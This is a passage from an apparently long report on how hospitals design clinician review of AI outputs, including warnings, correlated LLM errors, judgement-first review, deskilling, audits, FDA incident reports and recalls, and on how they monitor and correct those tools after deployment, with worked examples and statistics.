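| AI decides how many people review each case | There are many cases, most are normal, and the AI reliably picks out the risky ones | Mammography |
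| AI acts and a clinician checks afterwards | Errors are rare, mild and reversible, and waiting for approval would cost patients more | Acne creams |

A single service may need several of these arrangements. A prescription renewal system could renew a skin cream by itself, require a physician's approval for a drug that needs regular blood tests, and decline requests from patients who report suicidal thoughts. This saves most of the time physicians would spend on routine requests, but it depends on the system sorting requests correctly. A physician should therefore also check some of the requests the AI classified as routine, since any it misclassified would otherwise go unreviewed.

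## Designing a review that catches errors

A hospital that wants a clinician to review AI output has to choose what the reviewer sees, in what order, and what happens when they disagree with the software. The experiments on diagnosis showed that training and explanations offer limited protection, so changes to the review itself may matter more. Researchers have tested some of these changes on practising clinicians, but others only on students or software.

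### A warning beside the advice

A screen can show reviewers how reliable the software is in general and how far to trust it in the current case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using LLMs. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

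The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of each recommendation as a number and a traffic light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the light was meant to depend on the average of confidence ratings given to the recommendation by three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). It would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

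Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If that is an average over all six cases and the warnings helped only with the three faulty recommendations, the gain on those three would be about 15 points. The interval includes gains too small to matter. Both warnings appeared together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light helped more than the accuracy figure. The physicians worked in a single session of about 75 minutes. If they saw the light beside every recommendation for a year, they might give it as little attention as a repeated sepsis alert.

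Averaging can also hide one model's low rating. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%, and the three models rate a recommendation at 100%, 100% and 60%. The average is 87%, so the light is orange despite the 60% rating. A screen that also showed the lowest rating and the reason for it would give the physician something specific to check.

### When the rating models share a mistake

If all three models have learned the same outdated dose, they may all rate it at 100%, which turns the light green. A physician who doubted the dose then has three apparent reasons to accept it, so the error is less likely to be caught than if there were no light.

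Such shared mistakes are common outside medicine. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.56. For n models, a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent ones:

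n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three matching votes gave little more information than one. With these figures, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer, which is a reason not to have GPT-5.1 rate ChatGPT-5.1. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three from Google (0.40). Adding five smaller models to six leading ones made the group's errors more independent, but the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

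Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, where they tested four groups of three models on 200 written radiology questions. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option for 5.9% of the questions. In the group with the most capable models, the majority vote was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and about half of those wrong votes were unanimous. Giving models the same reference material can also create a shared mistake. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), retrieved evidence increased agreement among 34 models on 106 of 169 radiology questions, but the majority was wrong on 11 of those.

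The trial by Qazi and colleagues probably understates this risk because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 would not be especially likely to make the same errors that a person adds to ChatGPT's advice. The raters might miss ordinary errors more often, so a hospital should test the light on real mistakes before relying on it.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the software's. The software then shows both answers side by side and stores them, without using the reviewer's answer as input.

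Radiologists might catch more AI errors if they finish searching an image before they see the AI result, and two experiments suggest why. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, even experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI suggestion they saw was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which radiologists searched an image less thoroughly when the AI had wrongly marked it as clean, though they were much better at rejecting false alarms. A radiologist who has already finished searching can't cut the search short because of the AI result.

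The evidence for the order itself is weaker. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the two orders, and it didn't test how either one works when the advice is wrong. The physicians in the dermatology study all answered first, but they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

The main benefit may therefore be a lasting record of the disagreement. If a doctor changes "pulmonary embolism" to the AI's "pneumonia", the software can prompt the doctor for the finding that changed their mind. For a dangerous condition like pulmonary embolism, it can also send the case to a colleague who sees neither diagnosis.

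In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied medical students who had not yet started their hospital placements. AI helped most when the students' own diagnoses were weakest, but the students did not reliably recognize whether its influence was helpful or harmful. They may therefore need a supervisor to help them judge whether the AI's answer is better than their own.

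Some developers instead have the AI make suggestions before the physician has formed a view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that does this while the physician is still questioning the patient. The study reports a sign of overreliance. Suggestions at that stage could prompt a useful question, but they leave the physician no independent answer to compare with the AI's.

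Judgement-first review fails if people type a careless guess to reach the AI's answer. Even at 30 seconds per case, it also adds 20 minutes to a day with 40 cases. Hospitals should probably reserve it for decisions where a wrong answer could do severe harm.

### Source links and highlighting

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. Source links make verification easier. According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone added them to its AI summaries and planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and writing time.

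A good link opens the exact source sentence or test result beside the draft, with its date and author. If an AI tool also wrote the source, the screen should label it as AI-written. Otherwise, a false diagnosis in an old AI summary would look like independent support for the same diagnosis in the new draft.

A linked source may be incorrect. It may also fail to support the statement, as the misleading dermatology citations showed. Links can't reveal omissions either, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. To help reviewers find omissions, the software would have to mark every abnormal result, medicine change and planned test in the record that the draft doesn't mention.

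Highlighting can direct attention to the words most likely to cause harm if they are wrong, such as doses, units, dates, "left", "right", "stop" and "not". It should cover the transcript as well as the draft. If the software turns "do not take this with ibuprofen" into "take this with ibuprofen", the draft has no "not" to highlight. A reviewer who sees "not" highlighted in the transcript may notice that it is missing from the draft.

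Highlighting too much text makes everything look equally important, while highlighting too little may lead reviewers to assume that the plain text is safe. Similarly, students in the prescribing experiment missed dangerous drugs more often when the system flagged the wrong one. A hospital can test for both problems by planting errors in highlighted and plain text and comparing how often reviewers catch them in each.

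### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Software can handle routine cases and refer uncertain ones for review, but it has to detect which ones are uncertain. The simplest triggers for referral are facts about the case, such as a missing weight, two conflicting allergy entries or a patient younger than any the software was tested on.

A model's own confidence is a poor trigger for human review. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Across 34 models, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. A threshold low enough to let most correct answers skip review would also let many dangerous answers skip it.

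Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried to find errors that comparing a model's repeated answers can't reveal. They had a small LLM answer medical exam questions eight times each. For 59% of the questions, all eight initial answers agreed, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Their software checks whether the eight explanations support each other, then searches for evidence against the answer and has the model answer again. After this challenge, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

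The software combines the two checks into a score and answers only above a threshold, which the researchers set using questions with known answers. It answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. For 1,000 unanimous questions, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software answers | 553 | 50 |
| Software refers to a clinician | 447 | 84 |
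| Total | 1,000 | 134 |

A clinician would have to review 447 questions to have a chance of catching 84 errors, and another 50 errors would go out without review. The researchers tested only software, so the share of errors a clinician would catch is unknown. Their statistical guarantee assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, which is unlikely when questions about a hospital's patients replace exam questions.

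Comparing explanations seems worthwhile because models can give the same answer for very different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same clinical answer about 81% of the time, but the clinical concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%.

Referral fails if the queue is so long that clinicians approve cases without reading them. The person who receives a case should see why the software referred it, but should see the software's suggested answer only after recording their own.

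### A second reviewer for irreversible actions

Where a mistake can't be undone, a hospital can require a second reviewer before anyone acts. The benefit depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 65% of the errors (m = 65%), two independent reviewers would both miss 42% of them. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 54%, so adding the second reviewer would catch only 11 more errors in every 100.

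Reviewers who start from the same faulty draft are unlikely to be independent, as the corrected bladder outlines suggest. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original data, without seeing the first reviewer's decision. For example, a pharmacist might calculate a chemotherapy dose from the patient's measured weight and the treatment protocol, then compare the result with the approved dose.

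Each reviewer may also take less care because they expect the other to find any mistake. Waiting for a second signature can cause harm in an emergency, so a hospital needs an exception for urgent treatment.

### Time and workload

A reviewer has to reread the passage behind each statement in a draft to verify it, and has to read or remember the whole record to find what the draft omits. A fully checked draft therefore saves only some of the time spent writing, as this example with invented figures shows.

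| Minutes | Written by hand | AI draft, full check | AI draft, partial check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Reading the draft | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Writing or correcting | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 9 |

The full check saves 3 minutes, but it would save nothing if corrections took 5 minutes instead of 2. A doctor who knows the patient well needs less time to read the record, but this shortens both methods equally, so the saving is still 3 minutes. The partial check, which covers only the sources for the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up, saves 11 minutes but will miss an important test result elsewhere in the record.

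A partial check may be the right choice for a simple overnight stay. But managers who buy software on the promise of 11 minutes per patient can't also expect a full check. They should time the whole task, including corrections, before they add appointments to anyone's schedule.

### Loss of skill

A review can also get worse because clinicians who rely on AI become less able, or less inclined, to find problems themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and after that they switched it on or off depending on the date.

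The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
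| After the software, no AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the software, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained significantly lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous.

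This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for polyps, so they can't rule out that busier doctors searched faster. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, and part of those falls could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

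Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. She also notes that the detection rates were low by US standards (the target is 35%), so the result may not apply in the US.

Detection on AI days was also lower than before the software arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. A fall on both kinds of day could mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have lowered the unaided results in such trials, making the software look more useful than it is. To test that idea, researchers would need to know whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

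Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with an average of 28 years' experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But doctors with that much experience were also unlikely to lose their skill so quickly. If AI caused the fall, they may have become less attentive while still knowing what to look for. Attention might recover faster than lost skill, but the patients examined in the meantime would still have been at risk.

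The study is a good reason to measure how well people perform without AI, even though it doesn't prove that AI made that performance worse. Hospitals could schedule regular work without AI, but the patients treated then would lose any benefit of the software. Testing people on stored cases with known answers avoids this, though they may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

### A worked review of a discharge plan

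The procedure below applies these choices to an AI-drafted discharge plan. No trial has tested this exact sequence of steps. The invented patient is a 72-year-old man with rheumatoid arthritis who is going home after treatment for pneumonia. He normally takes methotrexate once a week, but his doctors paused it because it can weaken the immune system.

1. Before opening the draft, the doctor lists what she expects it to contain: pneumonia, the last day of antibiotics, methotrexate on hold and a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks.
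2. She compares her list with the draft in both directions. The draft doesn't mention the X-ray, and it includes a line she didn't expect: "Continue methotrexate 15 mg daily".
3. She opens the source for each medicine, dose, date and "not". The medication chart says 15 mg once a week, and a ward note says not to restart the drug yet. The line therefore contains two errors, and a daily dose could kill him.
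4. The record doesn't say who will decide when to restart methotrexate, so she calls the rheumatology team instead of guessing. She adds the name of the responsible doctor and the date of the decision to the plan.
5. Because methotrexate is so dangerous at the wrong dose, a pharmacist prepares a separate medicine list from the chart and the ward notes, without seeing the draft or the doctor's corrections. They compare the two lists and resolve any differences. A patient going home with only paracetamol wouldn't need this step.
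6. The doctor asks the patient which tablets he plans to take and when. He says he has methotrexate at home and will take it on Sunday as usual. She explains that he must wait, and he repeats the instruction in his own words.
7. She saves the plan, reopens it and rereads the methotrexate and X-ray lines before sending it to the patient, his GP and the pharmacy. Then she reports both the wrong dose and the missing X-ray, so that someone can check whether other drafts contain the same errors.

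## Monitoring errors after deployment and correcting them

The doctor in the methotrexate example found and reported two errors in one draft. The hospital can't tell from her report whether the software makes such errors every day or once a year, or how many her colleagues miss. To find out, someone has to collect information on many patients and keep collecting it, because error rates can change even if the AI model stays the same. For example, the laboratory may switch to different units, or a clinic may start to treat older patients.

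Many hospitals may have no settled way to monitor and correct clinical AI errors after deployment. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. The studies may have left out arrangements that existed, especially if they were written soon after launch, so they don't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it selected the studies.

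Nicoleta Economou directs AI evaluation at Duke Health in North Carolina, where she oversees more than 100 algorithms. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), she says that health systems still have no standard way to consistently detect when AI has contributed to a safety event.

### What each source of information shows

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
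|---|---|---|
| Override and edit rates | How often clinicians reject or change the output, and any sudden shift | Errors that clinicians accept, and the reasons for their changes |
| Audit of the AI output, the source and the final record | Error rates before and after review, and the detection rate | Very rare errors, and facts that nobody recorded |
| Planted test errors | The detection rate for the kinds of error planted | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
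| Patient complaints | Errors that patients notice, such as a disease they don't have | Errors that patients never see or can't recognise |
| Incident reports | How a particular error happened, including new kinds of error | How often it happens, and errors that nobody connected with AI |
| Recalls | Faults that a manufacturer or regulator has acted on | Faults at one hospital, and faults fixed in an ordinary update |

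Override and edit rates are the easiest to collect because software can log them automatically. Two reviews, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list override rates among the things to monitor. These rates are most useful as an early warning. If radiologists override 4% of outputs in April and 12% in May, someone should find out why. The supplier may have installed a faulty update, or the hospital may have hired several radiologists who distrust the software. A falling rate is also ambiguous because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

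### Why frequent edits don't prove careful review

Suppose two doctors each review 200 AI-drafted notes, and ten of each doctor's drafts contain one serious error.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 160 | 14 |
| Edit rate | 80% | 7% |
| Serious errors corrected | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 90% |

One doctor could reword most AI drafts but rarely check a dose, while another ignores the style and checks the diagnosis and medicines. A manager who judged them by edit rate would send the second doctor for training, although the first needs it more. The paediatric discharge trial found something like the first doctor's pattern.

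Sorting the edits by type helps a little, because a changed dose is more likely to be a safety correction than a changed adjective. But the edits still show only the errors that doctors corrected, and calculating the detection rate also requires the number they missed.

A hospital can estimate what share of errors clinicians catch by planting some. For example, it could add 50 wrong doses to test records and ask clinicians to review them as usual. If they catch 35, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. According to Healthcare Innovation, Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research centre at the US health system MedStar Health, said that 75% of physicians in a simulation missed the error when they reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients.

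Planting errors in real work avoids the extra care that people may take in a test, but a second person then has to remove every planted error that the first person misses, before it reaches a patient. The planted errors should resemble those that the software makes. If auditors find mostly omissions, planting only wrong doses won't show how well people notice missing information.

### An audit of 300 notes

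Auditors look for the software's own errors. Suppose they randomly choose 300 of last month's signed notes, compare each with the recording and the rest of the record, and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. If a share p of all notes contain a serious error, the chance that 300 independent notes contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of finding none in 300 notes |
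|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. A rate of 0.5% would produce a clean audit about one time in five, but a rate of 2% would almost never do so. The upper limit with 95% confidence is usually set at the rate that would produce a clean audit only 5% of the time, which here is about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after no errors in n cases, which gives 3/300 = 1%.

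At a hospital that signs 50,000 notes a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 notes with a serious error. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, auditors would need to review 3,000 notes and find no serious errors. At ten minutes per note, that would take 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for 300 notes. If the auditors found one serious error in the 300 notes, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, and if they found three, it would rise to about 2.6%.

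The calculation assumes that the auditors chose the notes at random. Notes that doctors volunteer, or that auditors take from one quiet clinic, may contain fewer errors than the rest. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If one faulty template causes most of them, 300 notes from a few doctors provide less information than 300 from the whole hospital.

The result covers only the software version and patients in the sample, and it is an average. If 30 of the notes came from the children's clinic, the upper limit for that clinic alone is about 10%.

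The least realistic assumption is that the auditors find every serious error. If they find only 70%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. A hospital can estimate how many errors its auditors miss by having two of them read the same notes separately. Say the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second auditor found two thirds of the first one's errors (8 of 12), so the 10 errors the second found are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they found 14, which leaves about one that both missed. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

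A hospital can't tell from signed notes alone how well clinicians review drafts. A note without errors may have started as a perfect draft or as a bad one that the doctor corrected. The hospital therefore has to save each draft before anyone edits it, and it should arrange this before buying the software. Suppose the drafts of those 300 notes contained 15 serious errors and the doctors corrected them all. The observed detection rate would be 100%, but with only 15 errors, the true rate could be as low as about 82%.

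### Incident reports to the US regulator

Much of the public evidence comes from incident reports, because audits need staff and access to records. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

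Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite 266 reports about machine-learning devices, dating from 2015 to October 2021. Most concern imaging machines. Researchers sorted the reports by whether the main problem was the device or how someone used it. The reports are now mainly of historical interest because they predate hospitals' use of LLMs.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
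| The device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Its use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Problems with getting data into the device accounted for 218 of the 266 reports (82%), but only 15 of those 218 involved faulty data, such as an image with part of the body cut off. In the other 203, the device captured no data at all, typically because of a mechanical fault or other breakdown. Another 25 reports described errors by the algorithm itself. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so the 82% figure can mislead.

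The problems of use included five cases in which a person checked their heart with a home monitor during a heart attack and it reported a normal rhythm. The monitor was designed to find irregular rhythms and couldn't detect heart attacks, so its output may have been correct, but at least one person delayed getting help because of it. In another case, someone planning radiotherapy on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target with a click. The colleague who approved the plan didn't notice, and the first treatment went to the wrong place.

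Only 18 reports were about use, and they described harm 4.2 times as often as reports about device faults (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Mistakes in use aren't necessarily four times as dangerous, though. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. A clinician who misreads a screen without consequences is unlikely to report it, so the mistakes in the database are probably the worst ones.

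### Why reports can't give an error rate

As with the TruDi reports, a count of reports means little without the number of times people used the device, which the FDA's database doesn't reliably include. Suppose device A has 300 reports from 10 million uses and device B has 3 reports from 10,000 uses. Device A has a hundred times as many reports but a tenth of the rate, at 3 per 100,000 uses compared with 30. Neither rate shows how often errors happen, because nobody knows what share of errors people report.

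Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about AI devices filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. They write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but in their own breakdown the four most reported types of product account for only 82%. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting.

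The reports also leave out important facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date. Two were labeled as deaths, but neither description gave any sign that the device had caused the death, so counting labels alone could overstate the deaths attributable to the device.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 of 691 AI devices. The other 655 may be safe, hospitals may rarely use them, or users may not report problems. Software that isn't a medical device, which includes many note-writing tools, is unlikely to appear in the database.

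### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report. Hospitals don't always return a recalled product, since the manufacturer can often correct software in place. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), counting a recall twice if it covered two devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 to diagnostic or measurement errors.

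Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's authorisation, about double the rate reported for all devices authorised by the same route.

Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, which could make early recalls look more common than they are. Lee and colleagues also calculated how long devices went without a recall, using a method that allows for this. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, another 3.1% in years two and three combined, and 1.7% in years four and five. The risk still seems to be highest at the start, so a hospital that adopts a new device should monitor it most closely in the first year.

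Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, but this association does not establish that the lack of reported validation caused the recalls. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company that fixes a fault without announcing it will look better than one that announces it. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years, so hospitals can't assume that a fault is fixed when they receive a recall notice.

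Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly different list and found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, though the search relied on product names and may have missed some reports. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the absence of reports as proof that a device is safe.

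In Ren and colleagues' data on 43 recalled devices, problems with use were the most common kind on record, affecting 12 devices, followed by software problems with 11. The researchers write that problems with use "most often triggered recalls", but they didn't establish what had led to each recall.

### How often trials report AI errors

Clinical trials could fill part of this gap, because researchers know how many patients took part and can follow all of them. But few AI devices are tested in trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested for their effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

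The trials that do take place may not report the software's errors. In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) set out a plan to count AI errors and patient harms across randomised trials. In early searches, they found that trials varied in how they reported harms and often didn't mention adverse events at all. This was a first impression from planning the review, so they gave no percentage. They also planned to compare how often the software was wrong with how often someone acted on the error, for example by giving a patient a drug that the software had wrongly recommended. Trials that report only average outcomes don't show whether this happened.

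### Reporting within and between hospitals

Hospitals already have systems for reporting falls and medication mistakes, and some are extending them to cover AI. Duke is introducing a box that staff can tick if they think an algorithm was involved, and clinicians who understand AI help review these reports. Problems that aren't safety events go to a separate inbox. MedStar has a similar option, but Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI contributed to a problem.

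A nurse who finds a wrong dose in a discharge letter may report a prescribing error when the cause was the AI tool that wrote the letter. Hospitals can label AI-written text in the record and store the tool's name and version, so that investigators can check every reported error for AI involvement without relying on the nurse's guess. Complaints need the same check, because patients often don't know that software wrote their letter.

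MedStar also plans to test its AI tools regularly. Ratwani compares this to a test from Leapfrog, a US non-profit, in which hospitals enter orders for fictitious patients to see whether their prescribing software raises the right warnings. Regular tests can reveal a fault before anyone reports it, as long as the test cases resemble the hospital's real ones.

A hospital that sees a rare error only once may dismiss it as bad luck, but an organisation that receives reports of the same error from five hospitals can recognise a fault in the product. In August 2026, ECRI, a US non-profit that studies patient safety, extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health care providers can use the network to report risks related to AI. Their reports should help to identify new kinds of error, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them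 unless hospitals also report how many times they used each tool.

Drug safety has relied on pooled reports for decades. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for monitoring algorithms in a similar way, which Embi proposed calling "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. However, a drug's ingredients stay the same from year to year, while a supplier can change an AI tool's software overnight, so a report about the tool is of little use without the version number.

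### When to act on a warning

A tool's overall accuracy can hide a failure at one hospital. For example, a tool might be right in 95% of cases at each hospital in a group. If a new scanner then reduces its accuracy to 75% at a hospital that treats 5% of the patients, the group's overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, to 94%, which looks like ordinary variation. Monitoring therefore has to cover each hospital, type of equipment and patient group separately. But each of these has fewer cases, so chance variation will set off more false alarms.

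Researchers can't yet say exactly where hospitals should set their thresholds. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists basic open questions, including which measures should trigger action and how to audit a tool when the true outcomes arrive late or not at all. For example, a cancer that an image reader misses today may not be found for two years.

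Hospitals have to choose thresholds for investigating or suspending a tool, and they should do so before it goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. A hospital might decide to investigate if the override rate doubles within a month, and to suspend the tool after a single error that could have killed someone. The thresholds will be partly arbitrary, and hospitals will probably need to change some of them after seeing the first year of results.

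### Correcting an error and finding the others

In this invented example, a hospital installs a new version of its AI discharge tool on 1 March, which sometimes lists medicines that doctors have stopped as current. On 10 March a pharmacist notices a letter that tells a woman to take two blood thinners, warfarin and apixaban, although her doctors had replaced warfarin with apixaban. Taking both could cause dangerous bleeding.

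The hospital's first job is to protect the patient. Someone calls her that day, asks which tablets she has taken, tells her which to stop and, if she has taken both, arranges a blood test or urgent care. Staff should do this without waiting for proof that the software was at fault. Other patients may be at risk, so the hospital also switches off the tool's medicine list straight away and has doctors write the list by hand.

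Staff then correct the letter and all its copies. The woman, her GP and her pharmacy have the wrong version, and a correction in the hospital's record may not reach them. The hospital sends each of them a new letter that clearly replaces the old one, and asks the GP and pharmacy to confirm that they have updated their lists. To avoid repeating the London mistake, whoever makes the correction should reopen the saved record and check it. They should also look for any AI summary or risk score that has used the false entry since 1 March.

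Meanwhile, someone else preserves the evidence, because an update can replace the faulty version and the supplier may delete old drafts or recordings after a set time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output affects care, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of the version in use instead of relying on the supplier's. Keeping the original draft matters most with an LLM, because running the same input again may produce a different answer.

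The hospital also has to find the other affected patients, because software can repeat an error for everyone with a similar record. Suppose the tool has written 2,000 letters since 1 March, 400 of them for patients who had stopped a medicine. A computer search compares those 400 letters with the medication charts and finds 30 with the same error. To check whether the search missed any, a pharmacist reads 100 of the remaining 370 letters and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the 370, or about 11 letters, could still contain the error. Reading all 370 would take about 31 hours at five minutes each, which is probably worthwhile when the error involves blood thinners.

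Everyone who received an incorrect letter should be told, including people who came to no harm. A patient may still have the old letter and follow it next month, and may be the only person who knows whether she took the wrong tablets. These reasons apply even though some hospitals may worry about alarming patients unnecessarily. The message should state what was wrong, what to do now and whom to call. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes patient communication and redress in its proposed framework for governing clinical AI, but does not present the framework as a list of existing legal duties.

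The hospital reports the fault to the supplier, and to the regulator if the rules require it. If the errors affect only medicine lists, the hospital can keep using the tool for the rest of the letter. If nobody knows the cause, and the next error could seriously hurt someone, it should withdraw the tool completely. Returning to the previous version is often the quickest repair, but it also brings back any errors that the update had fixed. Hospitals should work out how to restore the previous version before they need to, and make sure that enough staff can still write letters without the tool.

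Before the medicine list goes back into use, the hospital should test the repaired version on the letters that went wrong and on a new random sample. The new sample is needed because the repair may fix the known failures but cause a different error elsewhere. For the first few weeks of renewed use, doctors should check every medicine list against the chart, while auditors compare the raw drafts with the signed letters.

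## Responsibility when a reviewer misses an error

After a hospital has protected the patient and corrected the record, she may still ask who was responsible and whether anyone owes her compensation. Liability law determines who pays after someone is harmed, while safety regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets conditions for software before it can hurt anyone. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that the Act doesn't regulate liability directly, but it gives people the job of overseeing the software, which makes them more likely to be held liable when oversight fails.

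### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

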